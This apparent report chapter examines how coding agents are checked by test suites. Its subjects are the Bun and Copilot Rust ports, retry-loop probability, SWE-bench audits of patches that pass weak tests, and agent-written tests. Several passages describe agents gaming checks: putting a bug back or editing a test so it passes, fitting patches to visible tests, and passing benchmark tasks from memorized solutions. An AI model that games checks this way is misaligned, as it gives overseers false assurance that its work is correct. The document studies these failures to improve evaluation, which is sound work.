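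Bun's existing test suite was the main way to check that the Rust version behaved correctly. The tests are written in TypeScript and check Bun from outside, so they worked on the Rust version without translation. On one Linux system, the suite has 60,624 tests that make almost 1.4 million checks. After the first full run, 972 test files had failures, and two days later 23 did. Sumner merged the port on 14 May 2026, once the suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, with no tests skipped or deleted.

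The port nevertheless introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but does different things. This is a simplified version of one of them:

```
// Zig: the call runs in every build
assert(insertStale(file) == expected)

// Rust: release builds leave out the whole line
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)
```

The line appears only to check a result, but `insertStale` also adds a file to the list that Bun uses to update a web page while a developer edits it. Everything worked in debug builds, but the call was missing from release builds, so some pages stopped updating properly.

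Other mistakes resemble those in the shop's code. The Zig code ignored a leftover byte at the end of certain text, but the Rust replacement stopped the program when it found one. An agent filled in a placeholder of 64 where the Zig code used 2,048, which cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. The Rust code also processed colour markers after inserting a package's name instead of before, so "oxfmt" appeared on screen as "oxfmtr".

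The test suite had passed despite these faults, which appeared only with a release build, malformed text, a very large project or a particular kind of screen output. Real projects hit the lowered limit on file names, but Sumner does not say how most of the other regressions were found. After the merge, Bun's team added continuous fuzzing of every parser (the code that reads source files and settings). By July, the fuzzing had run the parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 pull requests.

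Nineteen regressions is about one for every 28,000 lines of Zig, which is few for a change this size, though no similar port by people exists for comparison. The count is also early, dating from 8 July, eight weeks after the merge and before the general release. The port already had many users by then, because Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had run on it since 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed that his copy of Claude Code contained the unreleased version. Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the switch, but he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model that did the work.

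Gergely writes in *The Pulse* that repeating the result requires an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well. Sumner started with both, but few projects do.

### Rebuilding GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub took a more gradual route when it moved its Copilot agent's runtime, which manages the agent's sessions, tools and calls to models, from TypeScript to Rust. The migration took about 14 and a half weeks and produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. According to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Toub led the work and agents wrote most of the code for roughly $120,000.

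Sumner had rejected a gradual port because it requires temporary code to connect the old and new parts, but GitHub chose to port its Copilot runtime this way. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the new Rust code worked alongside the existing TypeScript, and that the team kept shipping releases throughout. The team checked the work with automated tests and human review across 128 pull requests. A gradual port makes regressions easier to trace, because a new failure probably comes from the part that has just moved.

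It does not make the code easy to read. If those pull requests contained all the new Rust, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each. Jovanović notes that no human read all 800,000 lines, which means that much of the confidence in the result has to come from the tests.

### Recording what the program does now

A team without a test suite like Bun's can write characterization tests as a substitute before it lets an agent restructure anything. The team runs the current program on a range of inputs, saves the outputs, and writes tests that check for exactly those outputs. These are differential tests with the old program's outputs stored in advance, so they remain usable when the old version no longer runs. An agent can produce hundreds of them quickly because nobody has to work out the expected results.

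For the same reason, they preserve existing bugs. Suppose the shop's team records the behaviour of `price` after the faulty members' discount was added. One test will require an order of 100 to cost 100. If another agent later restores the correct price of 90, that test will fail, and the agent may well put the bug back to make it pass.

A faithful translation can preserve an old bug, as Bun's port from Zig to Rust did. The Zig code contained an off-by-one error that could write past the end of a list of file names, but hardly any project had enough files to trigger it. The agents copied the error into Rust, where the limit on the number of file names was lower, so real projects triggered it and Bun crashed.

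The suite also contained a test that enforced an old limitation. It gave Bun a settings file nested 25,000 levels deep and required an error, to check that Bun would reject the file rather than crash. The Rust version used less memory per level and could read the file, so the test failed although nothing had got worse. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixes, and in each of those cases matching the old program's behaviour would have been wrong.

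Characterization tests are most useful if the team labels them as records of what the program did, not as requirements. If one fails during a pure refactoring, the agent should normally restore the old result. During a bug fix, someone who knows what the program is for has to decide whether the old result was correct.

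## The generate-test-correct loop and the arithmetic of imperfect tests

Whatever oracle the tests rely on, the generate-test-correct loop has the same form. It takes a request, a codebase, a set of tests and a limit of N attempts:

```
for attempt = 1 to N:
    change = write(request, code)                            # fresh resampling
        or   write(request, code, last_change, last_result)  # guided revision
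    last_result = run(tests, change)
    if every test passed: submit change and stop
report failure
```

Fresh resampling discards the failed change and asks the model the same question again. The answer usually differs, because models choose their words partly at random. Guided revision shows the model its failed change and some account of the failure. If the shop's agent accidentally removed the 10% discount, it would learn only that something was wrong from a bare "failed", but it could trace the problem to the discount from a named failing test ("order of 200: expected 180, got 200"). Neither would help with an order of exactly 100, because no test fails there.

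In this loop, tests guide the revision and determine when it stops. Liang and colleagues list other uses for tests, which can also specify the behaviour before any code exists, select among finished candidates, or score the work afterwards. They mapped the use of tests in 56 works and found that 35 use tests to guide revision and 14 to filter candidates. The hidden tests in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* only score the work, because the agent never learns the results.

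A test that works in one role may work badly in another. In an experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, the model Qwen3.6-27B always followed a rule stated in words. When the researchers conveyed the rule through tests and then changed the rule, the model followed both versions only 61% of the time.

When the agent stops also matters. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) found that tests the agent ran had passed at least once in 81% of the failed Claude Code cases it examined, and in 100% of the failed Codex cases. Other runs go on too long. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that only 18% of failed runs ended soon after an error the agent could not recover from, and it recommends a cap on recovery attempts.

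### Why more attempts don't make an accepted change more trustworthy

Let *p* be the probability that an attempt is right, meaning that it does what the request asks and breaks nothing. Let *f* be the false-pass rate, the probability that a wrong attempt passes the tests. Assume for now that right attempts always pass and that attempts are independent, as in fresh resampling. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

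```
right and accepted:   p
wrong and accepted:   (1 - p) × f
wrong and rejected:   (1 - p) × (1 - f)
```

After a rejection, the loop starts again with the same odds. So whichever attempt it stops at, the probability that the accepted change is right is

```
p / (p + (1 - p) × f)
```

This formula does not depend on the number of attempts. With *p* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.2, it gives 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.14), or 68%, whether the agent makes one attempt or a thousand. The tests are still useful, because without them only 30% of submitted changes would be right.

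More attempts do make it likelier that the loop ends with something to submit:

| Attempts allowed | Ends with a right change | Ends with a wrong change | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 56% |
| 2 | 47% | 22% | 31% |
| 3 | 56% | 26% | 18% |
| 5 | 64% | 30% | 6% |
| No limit | 68% | 32% | 0% |

Extra attempts turn reported failures into accepted changes, and about a third of those changes are wrong. That can be worse than reporting the failures, because a false pass doesn't prompt anyone to look at the problem the way a reported failure does.

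Unlike extra attempts, better tests raise the share of accepted changes that are right. Halving *f* to 0.1 raises that share to 81%. Reaching 95% would require an *f* of about 0.023, so the tests would have to catch nearly 98% of wrong attempts.

### The hope of unlimited retries, and the evidence against it

Repeated sampling looked very promising in 2024. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran an agent up to 250 times on each task in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. Using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, the agent solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with at least one of 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved more tasks than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the price.

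The researchers call the 56% "coverage", the share of tasks for which at least one attempt is right. They distinguish it from "precision", the ability to pick out the right attempt. In their experiment, they used the benchmark's own tests to pick it out. An agent at work doesn't have those tests, so it has to rely on the project's tests or ones it writes itself.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that imperfect tests limit how accurate this method can be, and the formula above is the simplest version of its bound. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a cheaper, weaker model's accepted attempts are, the weaker model cannot match it by making more attempts, even with unlimited computing power.

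To see whether this happens in practice, they used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises, and extended versions of both with many more tests. The original tests decided which solutions to accept, and the extended tests checked whether those solutions were correct. Each model wrote at least 200 solutions per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted solutions that were wrong. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of retries.

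One solution was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

A minority of tasks caused most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks in this part of the analysis, more than a tenth of accepted solutions were wrong. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the exercises are far smaller than a real codebase, so the measured rates are weak evidence about current agents, though the bound doesn't depend on the model's age.

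### Easy tasks leave the loop first

The calculation so far treats every task as equally hard. Suppose instead that a team gives an agent 500 easy tasks, with *p* = 0.9, and 500 hard ones, with *p* = 0.05. The tests have the same false-pass rate of 0.2 on both. The expected results are:

| Round | Easy tasks tried | Hard tasks tried | Right changes accepted | Wrong changes accepted | Share right |
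|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 475 | 105 | 82% |
| 2 | 40 | 380 | 55 | 73 | 43% |
| 3 | 3 | 289 | 17 | 55 | 24% |

For any one task, the chance that an accepted change is right is still the same in every round, but the mix of tasks changes. Most easy tasks finish in the first round, so later rounds are mainly retries of hard tasks, where wrong attempts are common. The share of a round's accepted changes that are right eventually falls to 21%, the formula's value for hard tasks alone.

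Stroebl and colleagues saw the same decline on HumanEval, where most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, they estimated that 58% of tasks were easy (*p* = 0.87) and 42% were hard (*p* = 0.13), with a false-pass rate of 0.25. With those values, the share of passing solutions that are correct is 84% in the first round, 58% in the second and 42% in the third.

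The best number of attempts can therefore be small even if computing is free. If a wrong change does as much harm as a right one does good, another round is worthwhile only if more than half of the changes it adds are right. In the table above, the second round is already below that threshold. If a wrong change does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 80%, and the first round is barely above it. At that ratio, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit on HumanEval was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. At a ratio of ten, under their theoretical model, most of the language models they studied should not attempt the tasks at all. The decline was much slower for some models, such as the Code Llama family, so no single limit suits every agent.

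A reviewer can use this without knowing *p* or *f*. If each attempt in the loop resembles a fresh sample, a change that passed on the sixth attempt is more suspect than one that passed on the first, because the task is probably harder.

### When the tests reject right changes

Tests can also fail a correct change. If they accept a right attempt with probability *t*, the formula becomes

```
p × t / (p × t + (1 - p) × f)
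```

Suppose each attempted change is right with probability *p* = 0.3, and the tests pass a wrong change with probability *f* = 0.2. If the tests pass every right change, 68% of accepted changes are right. If they pass a right change with probability *t* = 0.75, that share falls to 62%. If *f* were zero, false rejections would only waste attempts. When *f* is above zero, each false rejection leads to another attempt, which may be wrong and still pass.

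False rejections are common enough to matter. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite tasks had flaky tests, which can give different results on the same code. They also ran the known correct solutions to 122 competition problems from CodeContests, and for 35 of the problems at least one failed. Some of these problems allowed several right answers, but the tests accepted only one.

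Flaky tests can produce false passes as well. Two of the SWE-bench Lite tasks involve Python sets, whose items have no fixed order. Some attempted solutions left the items unsorted and passed only when they happened to come out in the right order. If such a solution passes half the time, an agent that runs the tests up to three times without changing the code has a seven in eight chance of seeing a pass.

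A failing test doesn't always mean that the code needs to change. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that the test, the code, the environment or the interpretation of the requirement may be at fault. Model-generated tests are especially doubtful as requirements. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) got better results by using them as hints than by forcing every revision to pass them.

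### Errors that repeat

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, an October paper, extends the bound to cases where errors are correlated. For a single model, the probability of ending with a right change after *N* attempts is

```
a / s × (1 - (1 - s)^N)

a = p × t                  right and accepted
s = p × t + (1 - p) × f    accepted, right or wrong
```

The first factor is the ceiling from the previous formula, and the second is the probability that the tests accept at least one attempt. Iyengar averages the product over tasks, because difficulty and test quality vary together. Ignoring that variation badly overstates the value of retries. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems in a mathematics collection 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The figure calculated from each problem's measured success rate is only 61%,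 because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Different models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from switching models. Mixing one pair of models on the mathematics problems produced a gain of 1.6 percentage points, compared with the five predicted by treating their failures as independent.

Repeated checks can share errors too, so a second check is most useful when it fails for different reasons than the first. Iyengar examined eight language models that had judged answers to another set of mathematics problems, and at least six of them had accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine judgments instead of a single one raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of science questions, extra judgments helped.

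Strict checking also has a drawback when the agent gets only one attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that using a language model to accept or reject single patches cut the share of tasks resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct patches and the agent had no second attempt to replace them.

Iyengar suggests having a model make a few dozen attempts at tasks with known answers, measuring its error rates, and using them to choose the number of attempts and checks. Plans made this way came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost 2.5 points or more in at least one case.

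### What feedback does to the odds

Even the extended formula assumes that attempts at the same task are independent. Guided revision breaks that assumption, because each attempt starts from the previous one. Both *p* and *f* can then change from round to round, so the ceiling can rise or fall.

Suppose a failure message raises *p*, the chance that a proposed change is correct, from 0.3 to 0.5. If *f*, the chance that an incorrect change passes the tests, stays at 0.2, the share of accepted changes that are correct rises from 68% to 83%. But the message also shows the model what the tests check, so the model may repair only that case. If *f* rises to 0.5 as a result, the share is 67%, slightly lower than it was without the message. With *p* at 0.5, the message lowers the share whenever *f* rises above about 0.47.

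Feedback can also lower *p* by tying the model to a bad start. To separate the value of a failure message from that of simply trying again, Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, compared four kinds of retry on 378 MBPP tasks. The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). The table gives the share of tasks solved after up to eight retries:

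| What the model saw on each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original task | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Its failed program and a bare notice of failure | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

For the two smaller models, starting afresh worked best. Models that saw their failed program wrote nearly the same program again in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. Verma calls this anchoring. Adding the test output to the bare notice of failure made no measurable difference. Many earlier studies measured the value of feedback by comparing revisions with a single attempt. By that measure, the 1.5B model's revisions would have appeared to gain 12 points.

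*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) reports a similar experiment in which solutions also had to pass hidden tests. It covered 290 cases where small models had already failed eight times. Four fresh attempts solved 26 of them. Four attempts with the model shown its failed code solved 8, and adding facts from the test run raised that to 26. In this experiment, the facts offset the harm from showing the code but gave no advantage over starting again.

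These models are tiny by the standards of coding agents, and larger ones seem to make better use of feedback. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave four models five attempts at each HumanEval task:

| Model | Guided revision | Fresh resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |

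Revision also used fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), with less than half as many for Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The comparison is imperfect because only the fresh attempts used random sampling, and the 70B model's lead is just four tasks. Still, the result fits Verma's finding that the penalty for revision shrinks as first attempts get better, since being anchored to a nearly correct program is helpful.

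Across the seven models in Arimbur's main experiment, revision fixed about 77% of the programs that used an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong result. An undefined-name error identifies almost exactly what to fix. The first two rounds of revision provided 76% to 95% of the total gain.

Arimbur and Verma used the same tests to give feedback and to score the results, so their experiments can't show whether feedback raises *f*. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) avoided this problem by judging patches with hidden tests. At first, 229 patches passed tests that a model had generated, and 179 of those (78%) also passed the hidden tests. The model then revised failing patches with the generated tests in view. Another 22 patches passed the generated tests, but only 8 of those (36%) passed the hidden tests.

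That drop may have occurred because the model fitted its code to the visible tests, or because the patches that needed revision came from harder tasks, as in the second round of the earlier table. When the model saw only pass or fail results, not the tests themselves, its patches agreed less with the generated tests, which suggests that it had done some fitting. But slightly fewer patches then passed the hidden tests, so the test details had also helped the model make real repairs.

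### How far better models help

The best reply to the bound is that a better agent can change both *p* and *f*, which the bound treats as fixed. If feedback or a stronger model raises *p* from 0.3 to 0.9 while *f* stays at 0.2, the share of accepted changes that are correct rises from 68% to 98%. Most tasks then need only one attempt, so retries can do little damage. Stroebl and colleagues' results support this reply, since stronger models' accepted solutions were correct more often.

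Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval solutions and found that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong solutions by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result, which concerns the share of *accepted* solutions that are wrong, while Iyengar's concerns the share of *wrong* solutions that the tests accept. A stronger model produces fewer wrong solutions, but they are probably closer to being correct, so a weak test is more likely to miss them.

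To illustrate, a weak model with *p* = 0.1 and Vicuna's *f* of 1.5% would have 88% of its accepted changes right. A strong model with *p* = 0.9 and GPT-4o's *f* of 31% would have 97% right. But if a team gives the strong model harder tasks because it is better, and *p* falls to 0.3 while *f* stays at 31%, the share drops to 58%. Iyengar therefore advises remeasuring the tests' error rates whenever the model changes.

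## How weak tests accept wrong changes

Automated program repair tools used the generate-test-correct loop years before coding agents existed. They took a faulty program and its tests, tried many small edits, and accepted an edit once every test passed. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from three such tools, GenProg, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. Most of the reported patches did not pass the tests they were supposed to pass, and had been accepted because of errors in the evaluation software. The overwhelming majority of the accepted patches were wrong and only deleted functionality.

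An edit can easily pass a weak test suite by deleting functionality. Suppose the shop's program crashes when a customer enters an expired coupon, and its only coupon test checks that this crash no longer happens. An edit that removes coupons altogether will pass. Qi and colleagues built a tool called Kali that could only delete functionality. It produced more correct patches than the three earlier tools, and at least as many that passed the tests.

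Researchers call a patch overfitted if it satisfies the tests but not the purpose behind them. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) summarizes another early study, in which only 11 of 84 passing patches were correct. Those repair tools had the tests and searched for any patch that passed them. SWE-bench hides its tests, so when a wrong patch passes, it is usually because the tests don't check what the patch gets wrong, not because the agent wrote it to pass them.

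### Code that never runs and results that nobody checks

A test suite has a coverage gap if some of the code never runs during the tests. The shop's tests, for example, never open the refund page. Tests can also run faulty code without checking the result that matters. The orders of 50 and 200 both run the line that compares the total with 100, but neither reveals the fault. A coverage tool, which records the lines that run during the tests, would flag the refund page but not the comparison.

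The SWE-bench Verified task django-11276 shows how a local check can easily miss an effect elsewhere in the code. Django's `escape()` function replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes. It used to write an apostrophe as `&#39;`, and the task was to switch to Python's standard version, which writes `&#x27;`. Browsers display both as an apostrophe. But another function, `urlize()`, which turns web addresses into links, first has to convert the codes back into characters.

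The human programmer updated both functions. An agent called Trae changed only `escape()`, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, describe. For an address that contains "o'brien", the results are:

| Version | `escape()` writes | `urlize()` converts back | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | `o&#39;brien` | `&#39;` | works |
| Human fix | `o&#x27;brien` | both codes | works |
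| Trae's patch | `o&#x27;brien` | only `&#39;` | goes to the wrong address |

The task's tests check what `escape()` returns, which is correct in both patches, but never pass the result to `urlize()`. Trae's patch therefore counted as resolving the issue, although it broke links that used to work. Measuring coverage of the agent's edit would not have helped, because the tests run the function it changed and the fault lies in another function that it should have changed. Li and colleagues generated a test that sends an address through both functions and checks the final link, and Trae's patch fails it.

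To find out how often tests leave such room, they made small, deliberately wrong changes to the human fixes. Some came from 32 fixed rules, such as replacing `>` with `>=`, and others from the model GPT-5-mini. On 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one wrong version passed all the original tests. The researchers then examined 77 of those tasks to see why:

| Why a wrong version passed | Tasks | Example |
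|---|---|---|
| The tests try too few inputs | 43 | They try one security setting out of several |
| The tests skip a path that the fix changed | 15 | They run a customized version but not the default |
| The tests check too little of the result | 13 | They check a list's contents but not the type of its items |
| The tests run in an unusually clean environment | 6 | The password variable is never already set |

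Only about a fifth of these cases are coverage gaps in the plain sense, but coverage was still poor. On the 211 tasks for which Li and colleagues produced extra tests, the original tests ran on average only 41% of the lines in the changed code.

### Four audits of SWE-bench Verified

A task that could accept a wrong patch may not have done so, so several teams have tried to count the wrong patches among those that agents submitted.

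Wang and colleagues studied three agents that had resolved between 53% and 62% of SWE-bench tasks. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human pull request edited, so they first ran each project's whole test suite. Of the 877 passing patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test elsewhere in the project. The agents could have caught these regressions by running the existing tests.

Next, they compared each patch with the human fix using PatchDiff, a tool that finds functions that lead to the changed code, then uses a small language model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It runs each test 20 times with each patch to remove flaky ones. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 patches (29.6%).

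A difference is not necessarily a mistake, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. In one undecided case, a charting program crashed when a user tried to save a figure, because one component could not be stored. The agent's patch dropped that component, while the human fix made it available again after loading. The issue did not specify which behaviour users wanted.

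If the sample is representative, about 74 of the 260 patches were certainly wrong. Only the full test suite had caught another 23, which brings the estimated total to 97, or 11% of all passing patches. Half of the 22 certainly wrong patches in the sample had passed the full suite, so running every existing test would catch many more wrong patches, but not all of them.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for each task. When an agent's patch and the human fix gave different results, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests were inadequate. They found 26 tasks with inadequate tests, and 92 of the 584 passing patches on those tasks were wrong. One task asked for a curve-fitting function that handles missing data. The original test used data with gaps in both columns, so a patch passed even though it stopped with an error when only one column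 had a gap.

They also found that the evaluation software misread the test logs, sometimes taking a test's description for its name. These errors affected the test lists of 271 tasks. Correcting them exposed 79 wrongly accepted patches, and the extra tests brought the total to 169.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched much harder for wrong patches that pass the tests. GPT-5 wrote broader tests using the human fix as a reference, loosened those that seemed tied to the fix's details, and added tests for relevant code that the tests still did not run. It then planted faults in the fix, a technique called mutation testing, to create wrong versions that passed the original tests, and wrote more tests to reject any that the broader tests still accepted. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches (19.78%) from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The top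 agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, moving it from first place to fifth.

Some of the rejected patches are plainly wrong. One task was to make Django's "Save as new" button depend on permission to add records instead of permission to change them. An agent made it require both, so users who could add records but not change them still didn't see the button. None of the original tests covered such a user.

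The figures from each stage of SWE-ABS suggest that tests accept wrong changes more because they leave results unchecked than because they leave code unrun. The first generated tests rejected at least one patch on 190 tasks. Filling coverage gaps raised that to 198, and planting faults raised it to 251. But the tool looked for unrun code only in the same function or class as the edit, so it would miss a gap like the shop's refund page.

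Li and colleagues' tests had a smaller effect, lowering the scores of the ten highest-ranked agents by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points and rejecting 329 patches in all.

### Why the estimates differ

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the audits examined different patches and had different standards for calling one wrong:

| Audit | Passing patches examined | Judged wrong | Who or what decided |
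|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 from three agents | about 11% | The full test suite, and people's judgement of a sample |
| UTBoost | 584, all on 26 tasks with weak tests | 15.7% | New tests, with people checking disagreements |
| Li and colleagues | about 3,850 from ten agents | 8.5% | New tests, after automatic screening |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 from 30 agents | 19.8% | New tests, after people corrected some |

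UTBoost's 15.7% leaves out the 474 tasks where it found no weakness, so the share across the whole benchmark is much smaller.

How far an agent's score falls also depends heavily on how thoroughly auditors search for wrong changes. Trae, using the model Doubao-Seed-Code, originally scored 78.8%. Li and colleagues' tests lowered that to 72.4%, and those from SWE-ABS lowered it to 62.2%. UTBoost's tests lowered it to 77.8% in the SWE-ABS comparison, but to 75.6% when Li and colleagues ran UTBoost with a newer model.

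Each method also rejects many patches that another accepts. When Li and colleagues compared their own tests with UTBoost's on the same ten agents, their tests rejected 329 patches and UTBoost's rejected 129, with only 14 in common. Together they rejected 444, or 11.5% of the passing patches. If most of those rejections are right, each method misses many wrong patches.

How each study treats doubtful cases may matter most. Wang and colleagues counted a patch as wrong only if they were certain. Counting all 51 undecided patches as wrong too would have raised their estimate from 11% to about 31%. SWE-ABS has no undecided category, so a patch that fails a strengthened test counts as wrong.

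All these figures describe older models. Wang and colleagues evaluated agents from around the end of 2024, as did UTBoost, and the other two audits used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may not solve the problem. With the same simple scaffold, GPT-4o scored 23.2% on the original tests and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 74.4%, but SWE-ABS still rejected 22% of Opus 4.5's passing patches, compared with 28% of GPT-4o's. This fits Iyengar's finding that stronger models make fewer mistakes but that weak tests miss more of them.

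### Tests that reject correct work

Strengthened tests can require details of the human fix that the task did not specify. One SWE-bench task was to fix a crash in pytest when it displayed a certain kind of data. The human fix happened to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and SWE-ABS generated a test that required at most 42. A patch that stopped the crash but displayed more text would have failed.

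Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found this kind of fault in 53. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.78%. Leaving out the new tests for those 53 tasks instead reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683 (15.2%) and the average fall in agents' scores from 14.56 to 11.22 percentage points. Such faults therefore account for some of the effect but not most of it, provided that the inspection found nearly all of them.

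That is hard to be sure of. Wang and colleagues could not decide about two-thirds of the patches they examined, whereas the SWE-ABS inspection classed every task's tests as either legitimate or too strict. Another SWE-ABS example is debatable. The task was to make Django pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be text. The human fix converted the password to text first, but 25 agents' patches did not, so they fail if the password is stored as a number. The request, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention such passwords.

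Li and colleagues took more precautions. They rewrote the human fixes without changing their behaviour, for example by renaming variables, and discarded any new test that failed on a rewritten version. This check and a screening by a language model removed 23% of the candidate tests. They then examined 66 of the rejected agent patches and judged them all invalid, although they also mention one ambiguous rejection. The best reading of the four audits is that roughly one in ten passing patches from agents of that period was wrong. The rate could be one in five, but only if many unstated details count as requirements.

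The original tests, written by people, can also be too strict. This was one of OpenAI's two reasons for giving up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, alongside the evidence that models had memorized solutions. Its reviewers examined 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers checked each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

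- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the implementation that the task did not specify.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functionality that the description left out.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

In pylint-4551, for example, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A correct solution that uses another name fails before the tests check any of its behaviour. OpenAI had tried to screen out such tasks when it built SWE-bench Verified, but this one remained in the benchmark. In sympy-18199, the tests check all three bugs that the human pull request fixed, but the agent receives a description of only one.

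OpenAI chose to audit tasks that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among the tasks OpenAI did not audit.

Models can pass tests like these through memory rather than skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that a later Django version had added it. Vals AI measured a 97% score for Claude Opus 5, so that model must have passed about 67 of the 82 tasks even if all its failures were among them. It may have remembered the missing details or guessed them from the surrounding code, or some of the tasks may be more solvable than the reviewers thought.

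OpenAI's later review of SWE-bench Pro found both kinds of fault again. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated them, and a researcher judged 200 to be broken. In a separate review, with five engineers per task, the count was 249. The main fault was usually overly strict tests or inadequate or misleading instructions. Tests that checked too little were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents' review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers.

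SWE-ABS found weak tests far more often than OpenAI did, on 97 of the 150 Pro tasks it sampled. It counted a task as weakly tested if the new tests rejected even one patch that had previously passed, and it sampled only tasks that at least one agent had passed. OpenAI was looking for faults serious enough to make a task unusable, and closely examined only the tasks its filter had flagged.

Tests can be too strict and too weak for the same reason. OpenAI notes that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution. Such a test can require a specific function name and still pass when the function returns a wrong answer. An agent working on an established project inherits many tests written this way.

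## Tests the agent writes for itself

The shop's agent wrote both the members' discount and its test. The test expects a member's order of 200 to cost 170, which is 15% off. But "a further 5% off" can also mean 5% off the price after the first 10% discount, which takes 180 down to 171. If the shop meant that, the code and the test are wrong in the same way, so the test passes, as would any other test that assumes 15% off.

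The agent's tests can still catch slips, such as a mistyped variable, because the agent is unlikely to make the same slip in both the code and the tests. Suppose 40% of wrong changes come from misreadings, which the agent's tests never catch, and the tests catch 80% of the other wrong changes. The false-pass rate is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 52%. If 30% of attempts are right, 45% of accepted changes are right, compared with 68% if the false-pass rate were 20%.

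### Who decides the expected result

Besides who chooses a test's input and who decides its expected result, it matters who may edit the test later:

| Who chose the order | Who set the expected price | Who may edit the test | What happens if the code charges 170 instead of 171 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent | Agent | The test expects 170 and passes |
| Agent | Shop | Agent | The test expects 171 and fails, but the agent can change it to 170 |
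| Agent | Shop | Shop | The test fails until the code is right |

The agent can safely choose inputs in all three arrangements, as long as someone else can add more. Delegating the expected results is harder. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) asked five models to write expected results for ten known Java bugs from a description of the requirement, without seeing the code. Their answers matched the requirement more closely than the program, though accuracy varied widely between bugs and models. Ma wrote each requirement by hand from the known fix, so the requirements contained details that a real request might omit.

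In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), generated test suites caught at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code, even with explicit specifications and inputs known to trigger the faults.

### Tests that copy the code's faults

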